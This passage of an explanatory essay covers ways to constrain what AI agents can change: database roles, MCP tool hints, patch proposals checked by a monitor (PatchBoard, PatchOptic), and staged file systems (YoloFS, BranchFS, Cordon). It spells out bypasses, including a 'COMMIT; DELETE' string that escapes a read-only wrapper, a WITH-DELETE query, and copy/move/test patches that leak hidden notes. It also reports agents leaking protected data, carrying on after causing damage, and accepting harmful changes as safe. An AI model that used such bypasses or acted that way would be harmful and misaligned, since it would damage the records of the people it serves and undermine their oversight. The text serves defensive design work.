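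The exception is interior mutability, where types such as `Cell` and `Mutex` allow writes through a shared borrow because caches, counters and locks need them. If a programmer declares an appointment's slot as a `Cell<u8>`, code with only a shared borrow of the appointment can call `appt.slot.set(9)`. So a reviewer who sees `&record` in a function's signature still has to check the types of the record's fields. Code in an `unsafe` block can also bypass the borrowing rules, although the language treats many such writes as errors.

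These checks restrict only code that follows the language's rules. A scheduler supplied as a library of machine code could write anywhere in the program's memory. For a learned scheduler, the labels restrict the ordinary code that turns the model's output into calls, which is enough if the model has no other way to act.

### Holding a reference and using it

The references a component holds set an upper bound on what it can change directly. Gordon argues that this bound can be loose, because code may hold a reference that it never uses to change anything. He borrows philosophy's distinction between using a thing and mentioning it.

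One example is a thread containing the line `y = z`, where both variables hold writable references. The line makes `y` point to the same object as `z` without changing any object. The C# dialect still refuses to run the thread in parallel, because its inputs include writable references.

Programs with windows and buttons are a more practical example. In most of them, only one thread may update the display, and slow work runs on a background thread. When the work finishes, the background thread sends the display thread a small piece of code, such as "set this label to Complete". To build that code, the background thread must hold a reference to the label, so a rule against holding such references would reject essentially all code written for existing display libraries.

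For that problem, Gordon and colleagues used an effect system, which examines code and works out what it might do. It needed only two categories: code that may update the display and code that is safe on any thread. But Gordon found that an effect system for read-only access would be much more complicated, because it would have to track which names might refer to the same object. He also cites Pony's use in industry and an operating-system kernel written in the C# dialect as evidence that the looser bound is often good enough.

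The clinic has fewer options because an effect system has to analyse the component's code, and nobody can establish from a learned model's training that it never uses a given reference. But if the scheduler only needs to mention an appointment, the clinic can give it the appointment's number, much as Pony would use a `tag`, and keep the writable reference to itself.

### Database roles and query filters

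An agent often reads shared data by sending queries to a database. The clinic can create an account for this purpose. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it takes two lines:

```
CREATE ROLE scheduler_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, slot) ON appointments TO scheduler_reader;
```

If the clinic has granted the account nothing else, the database rejects its attempts to update or delete appointments, however the agent phrases the request. It also blocks the account from reading the column with patients' names, which write protection alone would not do. Documentation from the database company Fauna, for example, describes a read-only role that can read all the data in its database and recommends using it only in trusted settings.

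Stored functions are the main gap in read-only access. These are small programs inside the database, and some run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. By default, PostgreSQL lets every account call a newly created function. If the clinic has a function called `reset_day` that runs with the owner's rights, the read-only account may be able to clear the schedule by calling it. Fauna's functions can also run with an administrator's rights. An administrator therefore has to review which functions the account may call, as well as which tables it may write to.

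The alternative is to connect with an account that has full rights and put a wrapper in front to inspect the query text. The obvious filter accepts only queries that begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading. But `SELECT reset_day()` begins that way too. Many ordinary reports begin with `WITH`, so the clinic will probably have to allow that as well, and PostgreSQL then accepts this:

```
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM appointments RETURNING id)
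SELECT * FROM gone;
```

A reliable filter has to interpret every query exactly as the database does, including features that future versions add.

In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw in a wrapper meant to give agents read-only access to PostgreSQL. The wrapper opened a read-only transaction (a group of statements that the database applies or discards together), sent the agent's text, and then discarded the transaction. An attacker could get around this with text such as `COMMIT; DELETE FROM appointments;`. The first statement ended the read-only transaction, so the second ran with the account's full rights, and the wrapper's attempt to discard the transaction had no effect.

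The fix was to send the text as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement, so nothing could follow the `COMMIT`. That removed this vulnerability, but the next one would be just as serious if the account still had full rights. With the `scheduler_reader` account, the original attack would have ended the transaction, but the database would have refused the deletion.

### The read-only hint on agents' tools

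Many agents reach databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for servers to offer tools to a model. A server can label each tool with annotations such as `readOnlyHint`, which is meant to be true if the tool doesn't modify its environment. The client, the program that connects the model to the server, can use this annotation to decide whether to ask the user before calling the tool.

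The protocol does not enforce the read-only hint. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations in that revision. The target release date for the next revision is March 2027.

In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that a server could claim to be read-only "and delete your files anyway". When the project first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised this problem, wondering how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the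 project's programming libraries, is stricter and advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

Clients most often use annotations to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. A client might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server marks it read-only. If that annotation is wrong, the user loses the chance to confirm a change. This can happen by accident, for example when a developer adds a write to an existing tool and forgets to update the annotation. By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may make destructive changes, but the blog post reports that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

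The post recommends putting real guarantees in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. If the clinic runs the tool server, it can connect the server through the `scheduler_reader` account. If the scheduler's supplier runs the server, the clinic can give the supplier only that account. In both cases the database rejects the server's writes, so an incorrect hint does much less harm.

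### Reads that change something

Some reads have side effects by design. Suppose the clinic's record system marks a laboratory result as seen when anyone opens it, and then removes it from the doctor's list of new results. If the scheduler opens results to judge which patients are urgent, it clears them from that list without writing anything itself, and the doctor may never look at them.

Reading from a database can also have side effects through triggers, code that runs automatically when data changes. A plain `SELECT` does not fire a trigger in PostgreSQL, but if the clinic's reading function adds a line to an access log, a trigger on the log may send an email or update a counter. Even a plain read can cause trouble if the scheduler leaves its transaction open for hours, because PostgreSQL then has to keep old row versions it would normally remove.

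Reads also use resources. KeyKOS attached a meter to each running program that counted down as the program used processor time. When the meter reached zero, the program stopped until somebody added more time. A program could hold a key that let it use the time on the meter but not reset it.

Paid services need a similar limit. If the scheduler looks up the travel time for each of 40 patients in each of 16 slots, it makes 640 look-ups per plan, or 5,120 a day if it replans hourly for eight hours. At one cent each, those look-ups cost the clinic $51.20 a day, even though the tool changes nothing in the record. MCP's current annotations consist of a title and four yes-or-no hints, none of which covers cost.

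The clinic should therefore count these side effects as changes when it sets the scheduler's limits. It could add a way to read a laboratory result without marking it as seen and cap the number of paid calls.

### Acting on an old copy

A copy protects the original from the reader, but the copy can be wrong if the data changes while it is being made. Suppose a receptionist swaps appointment 12, in slot 3, with appointment 20, in slot 9. A program copying the record reads appointment 12 just before the swap and appointment 20 just after it. The copy now shows both in slot 3, which was never true. To avoid this, the program has to read from a snapshot, a view of all the data as it stood at one moment. By default, PostgreSQL takes a new snapshot for each statement, so two queries in the same transaction can still return inconsistent data. Its "repeatable read" setting uses one snapshot for the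 whole transaction.

Even a perfect snapshot goes out of date. Say the scheduler gets one at 9:00. At 9:02 a patient phones to say she can only come in slot 5, and the receptionist moves appointment 12 there. At 9:05 the scheduler, still using the 9:00 snapshot, asks to move it to slot 9. Slot 9 has room, so the facet's checks all pass, and the appointment moves to a time the patient can't make. Reading the live record makes such mistakes rarer, but the appointment can still change between the scheduler's read and its request.

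The July 2026 revision of MCP requires a `ttlMs` field in certain results, such as lists of tools and the contents of files or other resources. The field gives the suggested time, in milliseconds, that a client may reuse a result before fetching it again. A value of 300,000 allows five minutes, which may be fine for a list of tools but is long enough to cause the 9:05 mistake.

A version number is more dependable. The booking program raises it whenever an appointment changes, and the scheduler includes the number it read with each request. If the number has changed since, the facet refuses the move and the scheduler must read again. One number for the whole record would cause many needless refusals on a busy morning. A separate number for each appointment would cause fewer, but would miss changes elsewhere that affected the decision, such as a doctor going home early.

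## Can a component propose changes instead of making them?

The scheduler still changes the record directly through the facet, one move at a time. The clinic could instead ask it only for suggestions. The booking program sends the scheduler a copy of the data it needs, 40 pairs of appointment and slot numbers, and the scheduler returns a description of its proposed changes. The booking program checks the proposal, then makes or refuses the changes. The scheduler never holds a reference to the record, and a return value can't accidentally give it one. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) calls a language model "a useful proposer but a poor place to store final authority". It recommends that the trusted program treat the model's proposal only as data and use its own sources to look up the facts its decision depends on.

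Proposals also let the booking program check several changes together. Suppose slots 3 and 9 are both full, and the scheduler is trying to swap appointment 12, in slot 3, with appointment 20, in slot 9. The facet rejects either move on its own because the destination already holds three appointments. The scheduler could first move appointment 12 to a third slot, but the record would briefly show a time that nobody intended, and the letter program would add that time to the patient's notes. A single proposal can contain the whole swap, so no third slot is needed.

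### One patch from proposal to commit

The proposal needs a format that a program can check. Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*, defined one for JSON, a common text format for structured data. A patch is a list of operations, and each operation names the place it applies to by a path such as `/appointments/12/slot`. There are six operations: `add`, `remove`, `replace`, `move`, `copy` and `test`, which fails unless the place holds a given value. The swap looks like this:

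```
[
  {"op": "test",    "path": "/appointments/12/slot", "value": 3},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/appointments/12/slot", "value": 9},
  {"op": "test",    "path": "/appointments/20/slot", "value": 9},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/appointments/20/slot", "value": 3}
]
```

The booking program takes it through six steps.

1. It checks the syntax. The text must be a valid patch, and the clinic accepts only `test` and `replace`, since moving an appointment takes nothing else.
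2. It checks the write scope. Every path must have the form `/appointments/N/slot`, with N from 1 to 40. An edit to `/notes/12` fails here.
3. It copies the record and carries out the operations on the copy, in order. If the receptionist has meanwhile moved appointment 12 to slot 5, the first `test` fails and the whole patch fails with it.
4. It checks the copy against a schema, a machine-readable description of the form the data must take. The clinic's schema requires each slot to be a whole number from 1 to 16, so "nine" or 17 would fail.
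5. It checks the invariants. Slot 9 held four appointments after the second operation, but it holds three again at the end, and only the end result has to satisfy the rule.
6. It commits, which means that it puts the copy in place of the record in a single step, and it logs the patch.

The standard treats a patch as failed if any operation fails, but relies on the surrounding protocol to undo the earlier operations. A program that applies the patch to a temporary copy can discard the copy if an operation fails. Systems can hold back whole batches of file changes in a similar way.

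The clinic's write scope names single fields because write access to `/appointments/12` would let the scheduler replace the whole appointment, including the patient. Allowing the scheduler to add but not replace wouldn't prevent overwriting, because under the standard an `add` aimed at a named field that already exists replaces its value. The program must also compare paths segment by segment, because checking only the opening characters would count `/appointments/12` as part of `/appointments/1`.

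Other people may change the record between steps 3 and 6, so the booking program has to block their writes during that time or start again if anything has changed. The `test` lines miss relevant changes elsewhere in the record, as would a version number for each appointment. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-running agents, accepts a proposal only if it was built on exactly the current version. The check in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) falls between these two. The S-Bus server keeps a list of what each agent has fetched and refuses a commit if any of those items has changed since. In a test where agents planned data pipelines together, 590 of 639 commits relied on outdated data without this check, and none of 638 did with it. But the server records only what an agent fetches over the network. On Khan's main workload, that was 26.1% of what the agents drew on in a single step, and under 70%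 even when the server kept its list for the whole session.

Anything sent outside the clinic has to wait for step 6. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that holds outgoing effects in an outbox until after the commit, so a patient would never get a text message from a refused patch. If the booking program itself is down, nothing can commit. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) recommends accepting the pause, because letting components commit on remembered permissions avoids a visible outage but leaves records that disagree without anyone noticing.

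Few designs for agents' own memories include such a gate. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks. Of these, 200 dealt with writing state and 87 dealt with validating it, most of the 87 only implicitly.

### PatchBoard's acceptance rule

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, built a system of this kind for groups of language models that share a task. The models, called workers, don't talk to each other. Each one sees a limited view of a shared JSON record and returns a patch, and a monitor made of ordinary code decides whether the patch takes effect. For a patch Δ from worker *a* at step *t*, the rule is:

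Ŝₜ₊₁ = Apply(Sₜ, Δ)

Accept = Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, Wₐ) ∧ (Ŝₜ₊₁ ≠ ⊥) ∧ Valid_Σ(Ŝₜ₊₁) ∧ Inv_B(Sₜ, Δ, Ŝₜ₊₁)

The sign ∧ means "and", so a patch has to pass every test.

- Sₜ is the current record, and Ŝₜ₊₁ is the temporary copy after the patch.
- Syntax(Δ) holds if the patch is well formed and uses only permitted operations.
- Auth(Δ, Wₐ) holds if every path in the patch lies within Wₐ, the worker's write scope.
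- The symbol ⊥ stands for a failed application, so the third test requires that the patch ran without an error.
- Valid_Σ holds if the copy fits the schema Σ.
- Inv_B holds if the change respects the invariants listed in B, the task's blueprint.

The last test uses the old record and the patch as well as the new record, so it can limit the change itself. For example, it can require that at most five appointments differ, which nobody could check from the new record alone.

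Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where an agent has to do chores such as putting a clean apple on the dining table within 20 steps. Each system played 126 games five times, for 630 episodes, with the same model and settings. PatchBoard completed 533 episodes (84.6%). LangGraph, a widely used framework for connecting agents in a graph, completed 194 (30.8%), and Flock, in which agents publish their results to a shared space, completed 388 (61.6%). PatchBoard also used the fewest tokens per completed episode, 45,500, compared with 368,300 for LangGraph and 64,200 for Flock.

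These gaps are large, but the three systems differ in much more than their write checks. They divide work between agents differently, and the researchers configured the other two themselves. Comparisons closer to PatchBoard's design give better evidence. Two shared-memory versions, one free-form and one structured as JSON, completed fewer episodes than PatchBoard, so sharing structured data doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers removed parts of PatchBoard one at a time, two removals hurt most. Without the patch and schema interface, the cost per success more than doubled. Without the limited views, success fell by a similar amount. The smallest view they tried, 1,000 characters, also worked best. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing each worker less rather than from limiting what it can change.

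The researchers tested the limits more directly by injecting 200 faults of each type. The table gives the share of faults that got into the shared record.

| Injected fault | Free-form shared memory | JSON shared memory | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

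Giving the memory a JSON structure kept out most malformed data but only some unauthorised writes, because a write to another component's field can still be well formed. Any correctly programmed monitor should achieve the zeros reported for PatchBoard, so they are stronger evidence about its code than about the idea behind it.

PatchBoard also stopped 96% of runs in which workers got stuck in loops, because the monitor counts repeated refusals and repeated states. It tells a worker why recent changes were refused, which helps the worker fix mistakes but also shows it what the limits are.

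### A model writes the rules

PatchBoard's guarantees depend on the blueprint, which contains the schema, each worker's read and write scopes and the rules for what happens next. A language model called the Architect writes it at the start of each task. The monitor checks the blueprint against a hand-written template before anything runs, but the template only covers its form. For example, it requires every write scope to refer to a real place in the schema. A blueprint that let the scheduler write to `/notes` would still meet that requirement.

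Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantees assume a valid blueprint and a correct monitor, and they acknowledge that an overly permissive schema weakens the separation between workers. The Architect is also part of the trusted base because it works from the user's request. If that request contained text from a stranger, a prompt injection could widen a write scope before the monitor checked any patches.

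In the ALFWorld tests, schemas that the Architect wrote for each task gave better results than fixed ones, which is a reason to use a model here. But a clinic whose scheduler does the same job every day gains little from task-specific schemas, and its staff can write the scope by hand in one line.

### Reading, writing and copying

PatchBoard sets a read scope and a write scope for each worker. Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, added a third region. For each step of a task, a person declares:

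- R, the read region, which determines what the model sees
- W, the write region, where its patch may change data
- P, the patch-source region, from which the patch may take or test data while the trusted program applies it

The third region is necessary because a patch can use data that its author has never seen. Suppose the clinic lets the scheduler write a message for the waiting-room screen, and the scheduler proposes this:

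```
{"op": "copy", "from": "/notes/12/text", "path": "/screen/message"}
```

The destination is within the write scope, and the value is text, as the schema requires. The scheduler can't read the notes, but the booking program can, so it would fetch the note and put it on the screen, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. A `test` operation can also reveal hidden data. A patch could test whether a note reads "allergic to penicillin" and then make a harmless change. If the patch goes through, the guess was right. Bai and Cai therefore require every `from` path and every `test` path to lie within P, and P to lie within R. In their prototype, P and R are the same.

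The `from` path of a `move` has to lie within W as well as P, because Bryan and Nottingham define a `move` as a `remove` at the old place followed by an `add` at the new one. If the scheduler changed `copy` to `move` in the patch above, the note would appear on the screen and disappear from the patient's file. A program that checked only the destination would let a component with access to a screen delete medical notes.

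The regions also set the terms for delegation. If the scheduler (A) passes part of its work to a second component (B), B's regions must lie within A's:

R_B ⊆ R_A, W_B ⊆ W_A, P_B ⊆ P_A, and P_B ⊆ R_B

If regions could grow, the scheduler could reach the notes by delegating to a helper with access to them, much as Bob used Alice to change the password file. Because each region can only shrink, every helper in a chain stays within the limits of the first. Ding and colleagues call this principle scope non-expansion and include it among five rules for agents' lasting state. It could also make PatchBoard's blueprint safer if a person set the outer regions once and the Architect could only choose narrower ones for each task.

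### When two steps can change places

A clinic with several components will want to know whether the order in which they run matters. Bai and Cai give a test that uses only the declared regions. Writing X ⊥ Y when two regions don't overlap, steps A and B can change places if:

W_A ⊥ W_B, R_A ⊥ W_B, and R_B ⊥ W_A

Two steps can run in either order only if they don't write to the same place and neither reads what the other writes. A place overlaps with anything inside it, so `/appointments/12` overlaps with `/appointments/12/slot`. The scheduler can swap order with a program that prepares invoices from the price list, but not with the letter program, which reads the slots and would announce a different time depending on which ran first.

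The regions alone are not enough. For example, one scheduler might handle appointments 1 to 20 and another 21 to 40, each reading and writing only its own half. This meets all three conditions, but if slot 8 has one place left and both schedulers try to fill it, whichever runs first gets it, because the limit of three per slot covers both halves. PatchOptic therefore does not certify two steps if an invariant depends on both steps' writes. The proof also assumes that each step runs once, has no effects outside its write region, and always gives the same output for the same input, which language models often fail to do.

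When the assumptions hold, checking each pair of steps covers every possible order. Six steps have 720 orders but only 15 pairs. When the test doesn't apply, PatchOptic can run two fixed proposals in both orders on the current data and compare the results, which shows whether order matters for that data only.

### What the 46 cases measured

Bai and Cai wrote 46 test cases in six fields, including finance, medicine and software. The system should accept the change in 22 of them and refuse it in the other 24. They compared PatchOptic with five other arrangements, including one that limited only what the model saw and one that showed it everything but fully checked its patches. GPT-5-mini and the much weaker Mistral 7B each attempted every case ten times in every arrangement, for 5,520 live runs in total.

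When GPT-5-mini could see the full record, it leaked protected information in 25.9% to 31.5% of runs, depending on the arrangement. The arrangement that fully checked its patches still leaked in 27.6% of runs. Limiting what the model could see reduced leaks to 0.7%, and PatchOptic, which also checks the patches, reduced them to 0.2%. The accepted outputs were about as good as before. GPT-5-mini also graded the outputs and confirmed the leaks, so these figures depend partly on its own judgement.

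All three arrangements that checked the scope and stage of patches accepted no bad changes in the cases involving writes outside the allowed scope or at the wrong stage of the work. In those cases, Mistral got about nine bad changes accepted per round with no controls, and eight when the only control was a limited view. With the checks, GPT-5-mini's count fell from about three per round to none.

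The results are less encouraging for the 24 cases that should end in a refusal. With Mistral, PatchOptic refused only three per round, whereas full checks without a limited view refused six. Bai and Cai explain that a model that can't see a secret tends to make up a value instead of copying the secret, and the made-up value then passes the checks. It ends up in the record, although the secret stays safe.

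In a separate test without a model, the researchers prepared nine patches that took data from hidden fields through `copy`, `move` or `test`, including one that copied a secret software key into a public field. PatchOptic refused all nine, as did the arrangement with full checks and no limited view. An arrangement that checked stages and write paths but not sources accepted eight. This shows that ordinary write checks miss the problem and that the source check works on the cases written for it. The test didn't measure how often a live model would produce such a patch. The source check also can't catch a model that has seen a secret and writes it as an ordinary value, so the limited view is necessary too.

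### Capping the number of changes

The limit of three appointments per slot cuts the scheduler's 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible schedules to about 3 × 10⁴⁴. A cap on the number of changes narrows the choice far more. If a patch may change at most five appointments, the scheduler can pick *k* of the 40, for *k* from 0 to 5, and give each one of the 15 other slots:

Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(40, k) × 15ᵏ ≈ 5.0 × 10¹¹

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* appointments out of 40. Patches with exactly five changes make up nearly all of the total, since 658,008 × 759,375 is about 4.997 × 10¹¹. The clinic would then exclude patches that overfill a slot, and the number excluded depends on the day's schedule.

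The cap cuts the number of possible outcomes by a factor of about 3 × 10³⁶, but the worst one may still be possible. Even a cap of one change leaves 601 arrangements, including the current one. In one of them, a patient with chest pain has moved from the first slot of the day to the last. Moving all 40 patients by a few minutes would probably do less harm. The clinic could prevent the worst outcome by taking that urgent appointment out of the write scope, but a cap of five would still leave 4.4 × 10¹¹ arrangements. The count measures how much freedom the scheduler has, so the clinic has to work out separately which changes are dangerous.

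A cap makes a proposal easier to review, because a receptionist can read five changes in a few seconds. It also limits how much one faulty patch can disrupt the day. But eight patches of five changes each can move every patient, so the clinic should set the cap per day as well as per patch and keep the counter where the scheduler can't change it. When a doctor falls ill and twelve patients need new times, someone must be able to approve a larger patch.

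### Valid form and correct content

A change can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. For example, a patch that moves appointment 12 to slot 9 would pass even if the patient can only come in slot 5.

Both papers acknowledge that a permitted change can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues claim only structural reliability for PatchBoard, and 43% of the false claims in their fault test got through. On 240 questions from HotpotQA, which require evidence from several texts, PatchBoard answered about as accurately as the other systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues say factual work needs better evidence, separate verification, and human review where the stakes are high. They also warn that a clean audit log may give people false confidence. Bai and Cai list wrong but permitted values as a failure that PatchOptic doesn't cover. In one of their cases,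 a patch in the correct format gave a support request the wrong risk label. They add that PatchOptic relies on whoever writes the regions and will enforce a rule even if it is mistaken.

Accountants dealt with this problem long before there were language models. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) argued that businesses care above all about the integrity of their data, while most work on computer security had concentrated on secrecy. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists the three parts of the policy Clark and Wilson proposed: well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only in ways that preserve its integrity, as double-entry bookkeeping does, and the booking program's checks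 are a modern version. Separation of duties is meant to keep the data in agreement with the real world, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. A business splits an operation into parts and gives them to different people, so that the clerk who orders the goods isn't the one who confirms their arrival.

For the clinic, this could mean having a receptionist phone each patient before the booking program commits a move. That would catch the error with appointment 12 but require up to five calls per patch. A system can require such a step but can't ensure that it is done well. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor with a mathematically verified core, states that the monitor checks whether an approval exists but relies on the reviewer's judgement.

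The clinic can also turn some errors of content into errors of form. If the receptionist had entered "slot 5 only" in a record field, a sixth line in the schema or another invariant would have blocked the move to slot 9. This works only for facts that someone has recorded where the scheduler can't change them.

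## Can batches of file or database changes be held back for checking?

The scheduler can write its changes as a patch because it determines in advance which fields to change. Many agents can't do this. Suppose the clinic asks a coding agent to upgrade the letter program, and the agent runs a command that installs a newer software library. The installer downloads other people's packages, runs their set-up scripts and may create thousands of files. Neither the agent nor the clinic can list those files in advance.

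A common safeguard is to check the text of each command before it runs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that such filters fail in two ways. To prevent deletion, a filter has to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands. And a harmless-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can do anything that the script contains. In the cases of harm where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run with no approvals at all.)

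Copy-on-write instead lets someone check what a command did. The agent works on what look like the clinic's real files. When it reads a file it hasn't changed, it gets the original. When it first writes to a file, the file system copies that file into a separate layer, and the agent uses the copy from then on. When it deletes a file, the file system hides the original by adding a mark to the layer. At the end, someone else either commits the layer, which applies its changes to the real files, or discards it.

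### Six operations in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that works this way. It stores new content in numbered files and keeps a map of where each path currently leads, which can be a numbered file, an original file or folder, or nothing. A journal records every change to the map.

In their example, a folder `a` contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`, and an agent performs six operations.

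| The agent's operation | What changes in YoloFS |
|---|---|
| 1. Empties `a/x` to rewrite it | `a/x` leads to a new, empty file 1 |
| 2. Writes text to it | The text goes into file 1, and the map stays the same |
| 3. Deletes `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing |
| 4. Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to file 1, and `a/x` to nothing |
| 5. Creates a folder `c` | `c` leads to a new, empty folder 2 |
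| 6. Moves `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the original folder `a`, and `a` to nothing |

The agent now sees a folder `c/b` containing the new `y` and the old `z`, but on disk, folder `a` still holds its three original files. For the review, YoloFS replays the journal and lists the net result: `a` has moved into the new folder `c`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed.

YoloFS renames a file quickly because it only changes an entry in the map. OverlayFS, a layering system built into Linux, has to copy the file's whole content into the layer to rename it, which is slow for a 50-gigabyte backup.

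The agent cannot commit its own changes. Every process the agent starts has the YoloFS layer as the root of its file system, and the kernel blocks any such process from committing. It also blocks the agent from changing the access rules or answering its own permission requests. If the agent could commit, an injected instruction could include a commit, and staging would only delay the damage. This is a form of the separation of duties that Clark and Wilson wanted for businesses.

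The agent can still undo its own mistakes. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to any earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see those too.

Unlike a change, a read can't be undone. If a set-up script reads the user's secret keys, discarding the layer afterwards won't help. YoloFS therefore pauses reads of sensitive places until the user allows or denies them, and denies them if the user doesn't answer in time.

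### Eight corrections out of eleven

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command does hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deletes documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. In the remaining task, it inspected the program before running it and asked the user whether to go on. With YoloFS, it saw the damage in the list of changes and undid it in eight tasks.

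In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One set-up script had overwritten the project's settings with defaults for live use, which the agent considered "safe and expected for a dependency installation". Zhong and colleagues count these three as still correctable by the user, since nothing had reached the real files. But software answered the prompts in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would have rejected the changes. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes damage easier to notice. This applies with or without YoloFS, so the comparison is fair, but the agent might correct fewer mistakes in a large project.

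Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the same as for OpenAI's agent Codex. This counts only requests that stopped the agent from continuing, not the final review.

The layer adds little delay. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

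### Several attempts at once

An agent may try three ways of upgrading the letter program and keep whichever works. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system designed for this.

1. Fork: BranchFS freezes the current files and gives each attempt its own layer, called a branch.
2. Explore: the attempts run at the same time, each seeing only its own changes.
3. Commit: the first attempt to succeed applies its layer to the original files. The other branches become invalid, because they started from files that have since changed.

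Freezing the originals prevents conflicting edits, but it also stops everyone else from changing the originals. The clinic could freeze the letter program's code for an hour, but not the day's appointments.

Creating a BranchFS branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and committing one megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. But when Zhong and colleagues tested BranchFS as a competitor to YoloFS, they found it more than 20 times slower than the other file systems at operations such as renaming. A bug also stopped it after the first build in their Linux kernel test.

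In Wang and Zheng's example, each attempt checks whether it succeeded and then commits its own changes. That is convenient when the attempts are only competing with each other, but a misled agent could declare success and commit any changes. To use branches as a limit, the clinic would have to let only a program outside the branches commit changes.

Wang and Zheng also list several limits of BranchFS. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. If it gives the full path of a file outside the branch, writing through the link can change the real file immediately. YoloFS avoids this by covering the whole file system. Hard links are two names for one file, but once BranchFS copies the file, an edit under one name no longer appears under the other. Layers can't hold special files such as pipes, sockets and device files. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything that a program has sent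 over the network, passed to another program or done to a device. The researchers propose a new Linux system call, `branch()`, to keep the processes of different attempts apart and stop them reliably, but they have not built it.

Databases can be branched too. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, creates branches by copy-on-write, so a branch doesn't need a full copy of the data. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, report that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people. They don't say how or when they measured this. If the figures are roughly right, agents roll back 2.5 times as often per branch as people. Reviewing every branch would waste time, so the clinic should review only the one the agent proposes to keep.

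### Cordon's commit condition

A layer holds back files, but an agent's task may also include emails or payments. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction and set this condition for committing it:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

- T is the transaction, which includes what the agent read, what it changed and what it wants to send.
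- Cₜ contains the constraints at time *t*: what the user currently wants, what authority the agent has and what the policy allows. The transaction is valid if it meets them.
- E is the set of external effects, such as messages. They are staged if none has gone out yet.
- W and D are the writes and deletions of local data. They are recoverable if Cordon can still restore the earlier state.

The arrow means that Cordon commits a transaction only if all three conditions hold, which doesn't guarantee that the transaction is good.

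The formula separates local changes from external effects because they need different remedies when something goes wrong. Cordon makes local changes in a shadow copy, so it can discard them. It holds external effects in an outbox, as Mnemosyne does, but once a message has left, the only remedy is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. If the clinic texts a patient the wrong time, it can only send a correction. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, since resending could make a payment go through twice.

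Waiting until the end also lets Cordon catch harm that can't be seen in any single step. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message for colleagues on the chat service Slack. All three steps are routine. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the log, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word. This depends on a complete record of what each output was based on, which is hard to get because a model may draw on anything it has read so far.

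Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An ordinary agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of the existing defences prevented 14 and detected another 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. The researchers designed the tasks around risks that Cordon's rules cover, so the result gives little evidence of how it would handle risks for which nobody has written a rule. They also wrote the simplified versions of the other defences themselves.

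The rollback test gives better evidence for the shadow copy. The researchers ran five scripted failures three times each, undid the damage and checked whether the work could continue. With Cordon, the work could continue in all 15 runs. Restoring files with the version-control tool Git never worked, because Git ignores files it hasn't been told to track. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 runs, but it didn't restore changed file permissions.

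Cordon didn't make the agent noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, but it increased the average time for the risky tasks from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved everything. Its guarantees cover only operations that pass through it, so a plug-in with its own connection to the outside world could bypass the outbox.

### A live system has no spare copy

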